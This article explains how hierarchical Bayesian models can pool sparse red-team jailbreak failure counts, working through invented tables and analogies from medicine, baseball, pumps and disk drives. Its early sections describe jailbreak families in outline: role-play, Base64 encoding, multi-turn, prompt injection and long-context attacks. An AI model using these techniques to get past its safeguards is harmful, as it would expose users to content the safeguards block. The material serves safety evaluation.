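# Pooling sparse red-team failure counts with hierarchical Bayesian models

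## Red-team failure counts and the problem of small numbers

Red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system to find behaviour that its developer wants to prevent. Most attacks on large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are written messages. An attack succeeds if the model produces something it should have refused, such as instructions for a weapon or a secret it was told to keep. Testers record how many attacks of each kind they tried on each version of the model and how many succeeded. A developer can use the resulting rates to judge whether a version is ready for release and what to fix first.

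When red-team failures are counted separately for each kind of attack and model version, the counts are often very small, and many are zero. A hierarchical Bayesian model handles such data by treating the failure rates for different kinds of attack as related. It uses all the counts together to estimate how high the rates tend to be and how much they differ, which makes the estimate for each kind of attack more stable. No published study seems to have fitted such a model to real counts of this kind, so the case for doing so rests on the mathematics and on results from similar problems.

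### From attacks to a table of counts

A jailbreak is an attack that gets a model past its safety training, and a jailbreak category is a class of attacks that share a technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova et al., 2025) sorts the known techniques into seven families. Role-play attacks ask the model to speak as a character without scruples. Encoding attacks disguise the request, for example by writing it in Base64, a code for transmitting data as plain text. Other attacks take several turns of conversation, each of which looks harmless.

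An attempt is one attack on one model version. A judge, a person or a program, decides whether the model failed. The failure rate is the chance that an attempt of a stated kind makes the model fail. Testers observe the attack success rate (ASR), not the failure rate itself. The ASR is the share of attempts, or sometimes of attack goals, that the judge counted as successful. Each retrained or repaired version of a model is a new target with its own failure rates.

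Failure counts depend on the judge's rule. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), a paper on filters that guard a model against jailbreaks, uses a language model to grade each response against a rubric. A response counts as a success for the attacker if it earns at least half the score that a model without safeguards would get. The paper calls an attack a "high-risk vulnerability" only if it passes this threshold on more than five of eight target questions. The same transcripts can therefore yield two quite different failure counts, even if the judge makes no mistakes.

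Giarrusso and colleagues' own data show how quickly counts shrink when a large test is subdivided. They had 48 students at Sapienza University of Rome attack Minerva-7B, a small Italian and English model, for two hours each. The students produced 1,364 conversations, of which 185 (13.6%) succeeded. The counts are still adequate for attack families, with 105 successes in 696 conversations for impersonation and fiction and 13 in 139 for encoding, but not for single techniques. The "Do Anything Now" prompts appear in 22 conversations, with 7 successes. Incremental poisoning, a gradual multi-turn attack, appears on its own in 36, which would be four for each of the study's nine tasks if the students had spread them evenly. Most conversations also carry several labels, so the rows of the family table add up to 2,457 rather than 1,364.

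### Why so many cells are empty

A cell is one entry in such a table, for instance one category on one model version. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) measured how often cells contain no failures when the number of tries is very low. Broadwater gave four language models about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a public set of safety tests, and ran each prompt three times on each model. The temperature, which controls how much chance affects word choice, was zero. In 81.7% of the prompt–model pairs, none of the three responses was a failure.

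The average failure rate over all responses was still 14.4%. If every pair had failed at that rate, about 63% of pairs would have had no failures in three samples (0.856 cubed). One model failed far more often than the others, at 31.9% against 7–11%, but accounting for that raises the expected share only to about 65%. The remaining gap reflects large differences between prompts, since a few produced failures all three times and most never did.

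Three clean samples are weak evidence that a prompt is safe, because a prompt that makes the model fail one time in five will still pass all three 51% of the time. When Broadwater drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature zero, and 50 or 20 at higher temperatures, many prompts that had looked safe failed occasionally. For most prompts, the estimates settled only after 20 to 50 samples. Drawing 100 samples for each of 225 prompts on four models would produce 90,000 responses to judge. Repeated sampling also requires fixed prompts, whereas red-teamers change their attacks in response to what they see. The 81.7% figure is therefore not an estimate of how many cells a red team would leave empty, though the arithmetic of small samples applies to both kinds of testing.

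### An invented example

The counts below are invented. They represent one red-team exercise on one model version, with each attempt assigned to a single category. In prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. In a long-context attack, the attacker buries the request in a very long prompt.

| Jailbreak category | Failures | Attempts | Observed proportion |
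|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3 | 200 | 1.5% |
| Encoded text | 1 | 50 | 2.0% |
| Other languages | 0 | 40 | 0% |
| Multi-turn | 4 | 60 | 6.7% |
| Prompt injection | 0 | 25 | 0% |
| Long context | 2 | 125 | 1.6% |
| All | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |

The prompt injection row is the hardest to interpret. The testers saw no failures in 25 attempts, but the observed proportion of 0% is not a believable estimate of the failure rate.

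### What zero failures in 25 attempts can rule out

Medical researchers have faced the same problem in small trials where no patient suffers a side effect. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies*, derive an exact upper bound on the true rate in this case. If the true rate is π and the attempts are independent, the chance of no events in n attempts is (1 − π)^n. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance is 5%, and at any higher rate the chance is smaller. Solving (1 − π)^n = 0.05 gives π = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is 11.3% for n = 25.

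The bound is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3 and, for small π, the logarithm of 1 − π is close to −π. This approximation is called the rule of three, and for 25 attempts it gives 12%. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommend it for n above 30 in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, which they address to surgeons who report operations with no complications. Drug-safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups of patients, such as one sex or age group, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. The red team's use is similar, and in both cases every split makes n smaller and the bound higher.

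Carter and Woolson also use the formula to choose a study's sample size. In their example, seven patients without hearing loss are enough to put the rate of hearing loss below 31% with 90% confidence. A red team that wanted to put a failure rate below 2% with 95% confidence would need 149 attempts without a failure. Testing six categories this way would take 894 attempts per model version, compared with the 500 in the red-team example.

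### Why the usual error bars fail

Most published error bars for language-model tests use a normal approximation, which the central limit theorem (CLT) justifies for large samples. The interval is the observed proportion p plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is the square root of p(1 − p)/n and n is the number of trials. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out that when there are no failures, the standard error is zero, so the interval shrinks to a point and implies certainty. They also note that with a few failures, the lower end can fall below zero.

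Both faults appear in the table of invented data. The Wilson interval, shown beside the normal one, avoids them. It includes every candidate rate within 1.96 standard errors of the observed proportion, where the standard error is calculated from the candidate rate instead of the observed proportion.

| Jailbreak category | Failures / attempts | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
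| Role-play | 3/200 | −0.2% to 3.2% | 0.5% to 4.3% |
| Encoded text | 1/50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% |
| Other languages | 0/40 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 8.8% |
| Multi-turn | 4/60 | 0.4% to 13.0% | 2.6% to 15.9% |
| Prompt injection | 0/25 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13.3% |
| Long context | 2/125 | −0.6% to 3.8% | 0.4% to 5.6% |

Only the multi-turn row gets a normal interval that makes sense. (The Wilson figure for prompt injection exceeds 11.3% mainly because a two-sided interval leaves 2.5% on each side, where the one-sided bound leaves 5% on one.)

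Statisticians judge an interval by its coverage, the share of repeated samples in which it contains the true rate. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulations, nominal 95% normal intervals covered the true rate 92.5% of the time with 100 questions. Their simulated rates were spread evenly between 0 and 1, so most lay far from the extremes, where normal intervals perform poorly. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested twelve true rates between 2% and 98% and found that normal intervals had lower coverage, at 69% with 15 items, 80% with 30 and 91% with 100. In the worst setting, coverage was 17%. The Wilson interval's coverage averaged about 95% and never fell below 90%. The exact method of Clopper and Pearson, which generalises the zero-failure bound above, averaged about 98% and so gave wider intervals than necessary. Both papers recommend Wilson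 for a single proportion, and Arawjo makes it the default in evalstats, a software package for analysing AI tests.

The normal interval is unreliable when failure rates are low. If the true failure rate for prompt injection is 2%, a run of 25 attempts will contain no failures about 60% of the time, and the normal interval will then be the single point zero, which excludes the true rate. Bootstrapping, a popular alternative that resamples the observed results, has the same defect, because resampling 25 non-failures can only produce more non-failures.

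### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Bayesian statistics describes uncertainty about the failure rate with a probability distribution. The prior is the distribution before the failure count is known. The likelihood is the probability of the observed count at each possible rate. Multiplying the two and rescaling so the total probability is one gives the posterior, the distribution after the count is known.

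For a rate θ, the likelihood of k failures in n attempts is proportional to θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k). A convenient prior is the Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to θ^(a − 1) (1 − θ)^(b − 1). Multiplying this by the likelihood gives the same form, so the posterior is a Beta distribution with parameters a + k and b + n − k. The prior mean is a/(a + b), and Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, interpret the prior as equivalent to having already seen a failures in a + b attempts.

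Suppose the prior for the prompt injection failure rate is Beta(1, 1), which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely. The likelihood of 0 failures in 25 attempts is 0.60 at a rate of 2% and 0.004 at 20%, so this result nearly rules out high rates. The posterior is Beta(1, 26), which has a mean of 1/27, or 3.7%, and puts 95% probability on rates below 10.9%.

That upper figure is close to the exact bound, but the overall result depends heavily on the prior. Switching to Beta(0.5, 0.5), another standard uninformative prior, cuts the posterior mean from 3.7% to 1.9%. For zero events in 20 trials, Winkler and colleagues show that supposedly neutral priors like these can put the posterior's 95% point anywhere from almost zero to 13.3%. They add that such priors place half their probability on rates above 50%, which hardly anyone believes about a rare event.

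They prefer an informative prior. In one of their examples, a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging caused no serious reaction in 167 patients, so the rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%. But doctors knew that the old agent caused reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. A prior centred on that rate, with as much weight as data from about 28 patients, lowers the 95% point to 0.11%. This lower figure is only as trustworthy as the assumption that the new agent resembles the old one.

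Winkler and colleagues also caution against using an upper bound as the estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in a screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the test's false-positive rate seemed cautious, but it put her chance of having the disorder at 1.8%, compared with 5.3% using the posterior mean from an informed prior.

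### Separate estimation, complete pooling and partial pooling

The other 475 attempts are an obvious source of information about prompt injection, but the red team has to decide how much weight to give them.

Separate estimation uses only each category's own counts. It gives prompt injection a failure rate of 0%, with an upper bound of about 11%. Bowyer and colleagues advise analysing the parts of a benchmark separately because results from different sub-tasks do not come from one common distribution. The drawback is that the categories with the fewest attempts end up at the extremes. Prompt injection ties for the safest category in the table when ranked by observed proportion, but it is the second most dangerous, after multi-turn, when ranked by the top of its Wilson interval. Both rankings are due more to the small number of attempts, 25, than to the model's behaviour.

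Complete pooling gives all categories one shared failure rate. The estimate is 10/500, or 2.0%, for every category, including prompt injection, with a Wilson interval from 1.1% to 3.6%. The interval is narrow because the method assumes no difference between categories. Zero failures in 25 attempts is consistent with a 2% rate. Four failures in 60 multi-turn attempts is less consistent with it, because four or more would occur about 3% of the time at that rate. With six categories, one such result is only suggestive.

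Partial pooling estimates each category's rate from its own counts and from the distribution of rates inferred from the other categories. Bowyer and colleagues use such a model for test questions that come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage. In their simulations, it was the only method compared whose intervals had the right coverage across sample sizes, although they were estimating the overall rate and not the rate of any one cluster. For prompt injection, partial pooling would give an estimate above 0% and below roughly 2%, near 2% if the categories seem much alike and nearer to zero if they seem to differ widely. The estimate for role-play, which has 200 attempts, would depend much less on the other categories.

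## How a hierarchical model pulls separate rates toward a common one

A hierarchical model describes red-team counts at two levels. At the lower level, each category has its own failure rate, and the number of failures depends on that rate and on chance. At the upper level, the failure rates come from a common population, which a Beta distribution can represent. When there was only one rate, the Beta distribution described uncertainty about that rate. Here it also describes how rates vary across categories, including what share of them fail more than 5% of the time.

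### From two levels to one formula

As before, θ is a category's failure rate and k its number of failures in n attempts. With "~" meaning "follows the distribution", the model is:

k ~ Binomial(n, θ)

θ ~ Beta(a, b)

Each category has its own θ, n and k, but all categories share a and b. Statisticians call a and b hyperparameters because they describe the population of rates rather than any single rate. In practice an analyst estimates them from all the counts together, but fixed values make the arithmetic easier to follow.

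For given a and b, the posterior for each category is Beta(a + k, b + n − k), as in the single-rate case. Its mean is (k + a)/(n + a + b). Now let m = a/(a + b) be the mean of the population and M = a + b its prior strength. Since a = M × m, the posterior mean splits into two parts:

(k + a)/(n + M) = [n/(n + M)] × (k/n) + [M/(n + M)] × m

A category's estimated failure rate is a weighted average of its own proportion, k/n, and the population mean, m. The two have equal weight when the category has M attempts, and k/n gets more weight as the number of attempts grows. Shrinkage moves the estimate from k/n toward m by a fraction M/(n + M) of the distance between them.

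The prior strength M also measures how similar the categories' true rates are, because the standard deviation of those rates is √(m(1 − m)/(M + 1)), where m is their mean. If M is large, the true rates are close together, so an observed proportion far from the mean is probably due largely to chance. As M approaches zero, the estimates approach those from separate estimation, and as M grows without limit, they approach those from complete pooling.

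Nuclear engineers use the same two levels to compare power plants. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described Below* documents software that fits one Beta distribution to all the plants and then reports a mean and a 90% interval for each.

### The invented table, pooled

Suppose the population of failure rates is Beta(2, 98). Its mean is 2%, its prior strength is 100 attempts, and the rates have a standard deviation of 1.4 percentage points. The formula then gives these estimates for the six invented categories:

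| Jailbreak category | Failures / attempts | Observed proportion | Weight on own proportion | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Role-play | 3/200 | 1.5% | 0.67 | 1.67% |
| Encoded text | 1/50 | 2.0% | 0.33 | 2.0% |
| Other languages | 0/40 | 0% | 0.29 | 1.43% |
| Multi-turn | 4/60 | 6.7% | 0.38 | 3.75% |
| Prompt injection | 0/25 | 0% | 0.20 | 1.6% |
| Long context | 2/125 | 1.6% | 0.56 | 1.78% |

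Prompt injection has the fewest attempts, so its estimate moves the largest share of the way to the mean, 80%. The multi-turn estimate moves only 62% of the way, but its shift of 2.9 percentage points is the largest because it starts furthest from the mean. Under Beta(2, 98), fewer than one category in a hundred has a true rate above multi-turn's observed 6.7%, so the model treats much of that result as chance. If the true multi-turn rate really is that high, the pooled estimate is too low. The encoded text estimate does not move, despite the small sample, because its observed proportion already equals the mean.

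Pooling also gives different estimates for the two categories that had no failures. The estimate for other languages is lower than the one for prompt injection because 40 attempts without a failure are better evidence of safety than 25.

The uncertainty about prompt injection also shrinks. With the uniform prior, 95% of the posterior probability lay below 10.9%, and with Beta(2, 98) it lies below 3.8%. Most of that reduction comes from the population rather than the 25 attempts, since Beta(2, 98) already puts 95% of its probability below 4.7% before any prompt injection results are included.

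The estimates therefore depend on M. If the mean stays at 2% but M is 20, the estimates are 0.9% for prompt injection and 5.5% for multi-turn. If M is 1,000, they are 1.95% and 2.3%.

### Two sister models

The Beta-binomial model suits data in which each attempt either fails or does not. When records have no fixed number of attempts, only a count of events over some amount of exposure, such as hours of testing, the usual choice is the gamma-Poisson model. The count s for a unit with event rate λ and exposure t follows a Poisson distribution with mean λt, and the rates follow a gamma distribution, which covers all positive numbers. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh (1986), in *Robust empirical Bayes analyses of event rates*, give the posterior mean as (s + β)/(t + α), where β and α are the gamma distribution's shape and rate parameters. This is again a weighted average, with weight t/(t + α) on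 the unit's own rate, s/t. The parameter α corresponds to M but is measured in exposure instead of attempts. A red team that logged only tester-hours and successful jailbreaks could use this model. When failures are rare and attempts are many, the two models give nearly the same answers.

The other related model uses log-odds. The odds of failure are θ/(1 − θ), and their logarithm can take any value, so its variation between categories can be modeled with a normal distribution. The analyst writes log(θ/(1 − θ)) = μ + u, where μ is the population mean and u is the category's deviation from it, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. When σ is small, the model pools strongly, pulling the categories' estimated rates close to a common one.

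This form is more convenient when several things affect the failure rate, such as the language of the attack or the model version, because the analyst can add a term for each. Each term multiplies the odds of failure by a constant factor. For example, an effect that doubles the odds takes a 2% failure rate to 3.9%. However, the posterior has no simple formula, so software has to approximate it by simulation.

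### Why shrinkage reduces total error

A shrunken estimate is biased. If the true rate for multi-turn attacks is 6.7%, the estimate will be too low on average. But it varies less from one red-team exercise to the next.

In the Beta-binomial model, if the rates come from Beta(a, b), the average squared error of the posterior mean is exactly n/(n + M) times that of the observed proportion. With Beta(2, 98) and 25 attempts, the typical (root-mean-square) error falls from 2.8 percentage points to 1.2. With 200 attempts, the squared error falls by only a third.

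That result depends on knowing the population. In 1961 Willard James and Charles Stein showed that, for normally distributed measurements, shrinkage reduces total error even without a known population. *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations* (Efron and Morris, 1975) explains the result and tests it on data. Suppose each of J unknown quantities is measured once, with independent normal errors of variance 1. If the measurements themselves serve as estimates, the expected sum of squared errors is J. James and Stein instead start with any initial guess at each quantity and move each measurement toward its guess by a fraction (J − 2)/S of the distance, where S is the sum of the squared distances between measurements and guesses. For three or more quantities, this makes the expected sum of squared errors less than J whatever the true values are, and it is 2 if the guesses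 are exactly right.

The fraction depends on the data. When the guesses are good, the measurements differ from them by about as much as noise alone would produce, so S is close to J and the estimates move most of the way to the guesses. Poor guesses make S large, and the estimates then hardly move. Efron and Morris also show how the rule arises from a hierarchical model. If the true values come from a normal population with variance τ², centred on the guesses, the best weight on each measurement is τ²/(1 + τ²), the share of the total variance that reflects real differences. The James-Stein rule estimates this weight from S. In the Beta-binomial model, n/(n + M) is also the ratio of real variance to total variance.

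The guarantee holds even for unrelated quantities, but the gain may then be tiny. Efron and Morris give a bound for the expected total error when estimates are shrunk toward their own average. For six categories, it is at most 6 − 9/(3 + D), where D is the sum of squared differences between the true values and their average. If the six true values are equal, shrinkage removes at least half of the expected error. If each lies three standard errors from the average, the guaranteed reduction is under 3%.

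Red-team counts also fall outside the theorem's conditions. Efron and Morris had to transform their proportions to make the variances nearly equal, and they checked that this worked for 45 trials and true rates between 15% and 85%. A 2% failure rate with 25 attempts is far outside that range, and the most common result is zero failures. For such data, the argument for shrinkage depends mainly on the population model.

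### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris's best-known example predicts the batting averages of 18 major-league players over the rest of the 1970 season from their first 45 at-bats. A batting average is the proportion of at-bats that produce a hit. Most of the players had several hundred more at-bats that season. The shrinkage rule gave a weight of 0.209 to each player's own early average and 0.791 to the group's average of 0.265, which is roughly equivalent to a prior strength of 170 at-bats.

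| Player | First 45 at-bats | Shrunken estimate | Rest of season |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clemente | 0.400 | 0.290 | 0.346 |
| F. Robinson | 0.378 | 0.286 | 0.298 |
| Swoboda | 0.244 | 0.259 | 0.230 |
| Munson | 0.178 | 0.244 | 0.316 |
| Alvis | 0.156 | 0.239 | 0.200 |

On the transformed scale, the total squared error was 17.56 for the players' own early averages and 5.01 for the shrunken estimates, a reduction of 71%. The statistician John Tukey had said in 1972 that such reductions would not exceed 10% in practice. The shrunken estimate was more accurate for 15 of the 18 players.

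One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, an outstanding hitter whom Efron and Morris had deliberately included as an extreme case. His shrunken estimate was too low by slightly more than his early average was too high. Shrinkage can do much more harm than this to a single estimate, because the theorem limits only the sum of the errors. Efron and Morris note that the expected squared error for one quantity can rise to about J/4 times its original value. The risk is greatest for quantities that truly differ from the rest.

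Their remedy is to limit how far any estimate may move. In the baseball data, a cap of 0.68 standard deviations reduces the worst possible expected error for one player from 4.60 to 1.52, compared with 1 for the unshrunken average, and keeps 80% of the theoretical saving. The capped estimate for Clemente is 0.351, very close to his later average of 0.346. But the cap also worsens the largest error in the table, because Thurman Munson's slow start was bad luck and his estimate needed the full correction. A cap improves estimates for genuine outliers and worsens them for players who were only unlucky, and 45 at-bats are too few to tell which players are which.

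When sample sizes differ, shrinkage can also change how the units rank. Efron and Morris show this with blood tests for toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, from 5,171 people in 36 cities in El Salvador. The highest observed rate was 29% above the level expected for that city's age mix, with a standard error of 30 percentage points. Shrinkage reduced this estimate to 3.5% above expectation, and the city fell to twelfth. The next city's rate, 21% above expectation with a standard error of 4 points, dropped only to 19%, and that city moved into first place. A red team that ranks categories to decide what to fix first would see similar changes.

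The form of the population also makes some difference. A case study for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian models, fits both a Beta-binomial and a log-odds model to the baseball data. The Beta-binomial estimates run from 0.22 to 0.32 and the log-odds estimates from 0.24 to 0.29, so the log-odds model pulls the rates closer together. The two fits also use different hyperpriors, the prior distributions for the hyperparameters, so the form of the population is not the only cause of the difference.

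### A recent use in AI

The same weighting has helped calibrate reward models, which predict how highly people will rate a chatbot's answers. People use rating scales differently, so no single conversion from the model's score to a 0–100 rating fits everyone. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) fits a separate conversion for each of 1,394 raters, then shrinks each one toward the average.

On held-out ratings, the typical error was 25.52 points with a single shared conversion, 23.73 with separate conversions and 23.33 with partial pooling. Most of the improvement came from fitting raters separately, and shrinkage cut the error by a further 1.7%. Partial pooling beat separate fitting for 77.3% of raters. As in baseball, it reduced the overall error but not the error for every individual. These ratings are continuous, with at least six per rater, so the size of the gain is weak evidence of how much pooling would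 help with rare failures.

### Ten pumps

Reliability engineers have long had to work with few failures and unequal amounts of testing, as red teams do. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh published data on the failures of ten pumps at the Farley 1 nuclear plant. *Pumps*, an example in the manual for the Bayesian software package Mamba, fits the gamma-Poisson model to these data, with rates in failures per thousand hours.

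| Pump | Failures | Thousand hours | Observed rate | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 94.3 | 0.053 | 0.060 |
| 2 | 1 | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.101 |
| 3 | 5 | 62.9 | 0.079 | 0.089 |
| 4 | 14 | 126 | 0.111 | 0.115 |
| 5 | 3 | 5.24 | 0.573 | 0.600 |
| 6 | 19 | 31.4 | 0.605 | 0.610 |
| 7 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.952 | 0.868 |
| 8 | 1 | 1.05 | 0.952 | 0.854 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.1 | 1.905 | 1.557 |
| 10 | 22 | 10.5 | 2.095 | 1.985 |

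(Pumps 7 and 8 have identical data. Their estimates differ only because the software works by random simulation.)

Most of the estimates barely move. The observed rates span a factor of 40, so the fitted population is very wide and carries only as much weight as about 930 hours of running. Pump 10 ran for 10,500 hours, and its estimate stays close to its observed rate. Pump 9 has a similar observed rate but a fifth of the running time, and its estimate falls by 18%. Pump 2's estimate rises by more than half despite its long record, because the population mean, about 0.75, is twelve times the pump's observed rate, so even a small weight on that mean raises the estimate noticeably.

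Complete pooling would be a poor choice here. Together, the ten pumps had 75 failures in about 350,000 hours, or 0.21 per thousand hours. At that rate, pump 10 should have failed about twice, but it failed 22 times. The pooled rate is also far below the population mean of 0.75, which weights every pump equally. Pooling weights pumps by their hours, and the most reliable pumps ran the longest. A red team would see the same discrepancy if it made most of its attempts with attacks that rarely work. In the invented table, the two averages are both about 2%.

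Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh were concerned about units that do not belong with the others. Under a gamma distribution, the weight on a unit's own rate depends only on its exposure, even when that rate is far from the rest. They therefore propose that the logarithms of the rates follow a Student t distribution, which gives extreme values more probability than a normal distribution does. A unit whose data place it far from the rest then keeps more of its own rate. Efron and Morris's cap has a similar purpose, but here the protection comes from the assumed population instead of a separate rule. Gaver and O'Muircheartaigh see no fundamental reason to prefer either population and caution that neither can represent rates that fall into several distinct groups.

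### Ninety-nine kinds of disk drive

The pump data include no later record, so we cannot use them to test whether pooled estimates predict anything. Later records are available for disk drives. Amer and Long (2026), in *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013–2026*, analyse the daily records of Backblaze, a cloud-storage company. The data cover 504,624 drives of 99 types and 31,881 failures, counting as failures the drives that the company removed because it expected them to fail.

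The main model adds two things to a gamma-Poisson model. First, because failure risk depends on a drive's age, all drive types share an age curve, and each type has a multiplier that scales the curve up or down. Second, each multiplier shrinks toward a value predicted from the type's manufacturer, capacity, date of introduction and whether it contains helium, rather than toward one common mean. If a type has had D failures and the shared curve alone predicts E, its estimated multiplier is (α + D)/(α/μ + E), where μ is the multiplier predicted from those characteristics and α sets how strongly the estimate is pulled toward μ.

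The fitted α is about 1.3, so the prediction carries about as much weight as 1.3 failures. For one Seagate drive type with 5,790 failures, the predicted multiplier was 1.89, but the final estimate was 0.49, almost exactly the multiplier implied by the type's own record. Shrinkage matters only for types with a handful of failures, and most jailbreak categories would have that few.

Amer and Long tested their models on nine successive periods from 2018 to the first half of 2026, each time fitting them to the data up to the end of one year and predicting failures in the next. They scored each forecast by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual counts. Adding multipliers for drive types raised the total score by 2,569, with improvements in eight of the nine periods. Models that treated all drives alike predicted 28–36% too many failures, because unreliable drives from the early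 years dominated their data. This comparison is with complete pooling, so it shows that drive types differ, but not that shrunken estimates beat separate ones. Amer and Long also consulted the same test years while developing their models, so the results may somewhat overstate the models' accuracy.

Extra flexibility could make predictions badly wrong where data were thin. A version of the model that gave each drive type its own wear-out curve predicted 4.47 million failures for 2019, but only 2,048 occurred. Nearly all of the excess came from one Toshiba type that had only eight failures in the earlier data.

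Failures were also hard to predict for drive types with no history. The model could estimate their failure rates only from the drive's attributes, just as a red team would have only the population mean for a category it had never tried. Over the nine periods, the model predicted 769 failures among new types, and 126 occurred. Two Seagate types in 2020 account for most of the error, with 587 predicted failures and 43 actual ones. The full predictive distribution for new types was very wide but still scored better than any single-number forecast.

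The intervals for established types were too narrow. Amer and Long examined 169 combinations of drive type and year with plenty of data. When the model assumed that a type's multiplier stayed the same from year to year, its 95% intervals contained the actual count only 44% of the time. Some years were unusually good or bad for the whole fleet or for one type, so failures came in clusters, but the model treated them as independent given the rate. Allowing for such years raised coverage to 92%. Red-team intervals would be too narrow for a similar reason if testers built many of their attempts on one successful prompt.

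## How much a few failures reveal about the common rate and its spread

The ten pumps had 75 failures in total and the disk drives had 31,881, which was enough to show how widely the rates varied. The red team in the invented example has ten failures across six categories. Before it can shrink the category estimates, it needs values for the population's mean, m, and its prior strength, M. Ten failures give a rough but usable estimate of m, which complete pooling puts between 1.1% and 3.6%, but they give very little information about M.

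### Two ways to set the hyperparameters

An analyst can estimate m and M from the counts, which statisticians call empirical Bayes, or give them a prior distribution of their own, which is full Bayes. Both methods use the marginal likelihood. This is the probability of the observed counts for given values of m and M, averaged over all the failure rates that such a population could produce. With a = mM and b = (1 − m)M as before, the marginal likelihood for one category is:

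P(k) = C(n, k) × B(a + k, b + n − k) / B(a, b)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to place k failures among n attempts, and B is the Beta function, the constant that makes a Beta density integrate to one. Multiplying the results for all the categories gives the marginal likelihood of the whole table.

Empirical Bayes chooses the m and M that make this product largest, then treats them as known. The nuclear-plant software described earlier works this way. Full Bayes multiplies the marginal likelihood by a hyperprior to get a posterior for m and M, then averages each category's estimate over that posterior. The two methods give similar answers when the marginal likelihood has a sharp peak. When it is nearly flat, empirical Bayes still returns a single value, while full Bayes includes the uncertainty about M in its estimates of the failure rates.

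### What ten failures say about M

In the table below, the mean stays at 2% while M varies. The third column gives the marginal likelihood of the invented counts divided by their likelihood under complete pooling.

| M | Standard deviation of true rates | Relative likelihood | Multi-turn estimate | Prompt injection estimate | Chance that the multi-turn rate exceeds 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3.1 points | 0.14 | 5.5% | 0.9% | 52% |
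| 100 | 1.4 points | 0.71 | 3.75% | 1.6% | 19% |
| 1,000 | 0.4 points | 1.00 | 2.3% | 1.95% | under 0.1% |

The counts are about seven times less probable at M = 20 than under complete pooling, which is moderate evidence against a spread that wide. They are nearly as probable at M = 100 as at M = 1,000. A common rule is to keep every value whose likelihood is at least 15% of the maximum, which here means any M from about 20 to infinity. Over that range, the chance that multi-turn attacks succeed more than 5% of the time ranges from about a half to zero.

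The categories give conflicting evidence about M. The multi-turn result is 1.5 times as probable at M = 100 as under complete pooling, because four failures in 60 attempts fit better if the rates differ. But the observed failure rates for role-play, long context and encoded text were all close to 2%, which fits better if the rates are alike, so their likelihoods are multiplied by 0.67, 0.71 and 0.81. The two categories with no failures provide little evidence about M, with factors of 1.13 and 1.05.

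Empirical Bayes would give an M of about 4,300, where the likelihood is only 0.05% higher than under complete pooling. The multi-turn estimate would then be 2.1%. One more multi-turn failure would lower the best-fitting M to about 150, while one fewer would make complete pooling the best fit. The verdict on a single transcript can therefore determine whether the fitted model treats the categories as identical.

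With enough data, it is possible to estimate how the population varies. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) uses five parameters per model, also fitted by marginal likelihood, to describe how prompts differ in their vulnerability. Most of its results come from 100 variations of each prompt and 300 responses to each variation, or 30,000 responses per prompt.

Dense data can also show that the assumed population distribution has the wrong shape. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) tried to fit a Beta distribution to success rates for different harmful behaviours. Some behaviours succeeded on nearly every draw and a long tail succeeded rarely. A single Beta could not reproduce this pattern, so the paper drew no conclusions from the fit. Six categories with ten failures could not reveal such a pattern.

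### Choosing a hyperprior

A full Bayesian analysis averages over M instead of using a single value. If the three values in the table are the only candidates and are equally likely beforehand, their relative likelihoods give posterior probabilities of 7%, 39% and 54%. The multi-turn estimates under the three values are 5.5%, 3.75% and 2.3%, and their average weighted by these probabilities is 3.1%. The probability that the multi-turn rate exceeds 5% is 11%.

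In practice M can take any positive value, so the hyperprior has to spread its probability over all of them. The usual textbook choice has a density proportional to (a + b)^(−5/2). *Hierarchical Binomial Model*, a worked example in code, applies it to tumour rates in groups of laboratory rats. This hyperprior is uniform in the mean m and in 1/√M. Since 1/√M is roughly proportional to the standard deviation of the true rates across categories, the hyperprior gives roughly equal weight to equal-width ranges of that standard deviation.

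A hyperprior that is uniform in M itself looks just as neutral, but it behaves very differently. Nearly all the values up to 10,000 imply near-complete pooling, so it assumes from the start that the categories are alike. With the mean again held at 2%, the invented counts give these estimates:

| Treatment of M | Multi-turn estimate | Prompt injection estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Single best-fitting value (about 4,300) | 2.1% | 2.0% |
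| Uniform in M up to 10,000 | 2.1% | 2.0% |
| Uniform in M up to 1,000 | 2.6% | 1.9% |
| Uniform in 1/√M (textbook) | 3.4% | 1.6% |

The textbook hyperprior produces a valid posterior only if at least one category has both failures and non-failures. If a model version resists every attack in every category, the posterior does not integrate to a finite value, and the analyst needs a more informative hyperprior.

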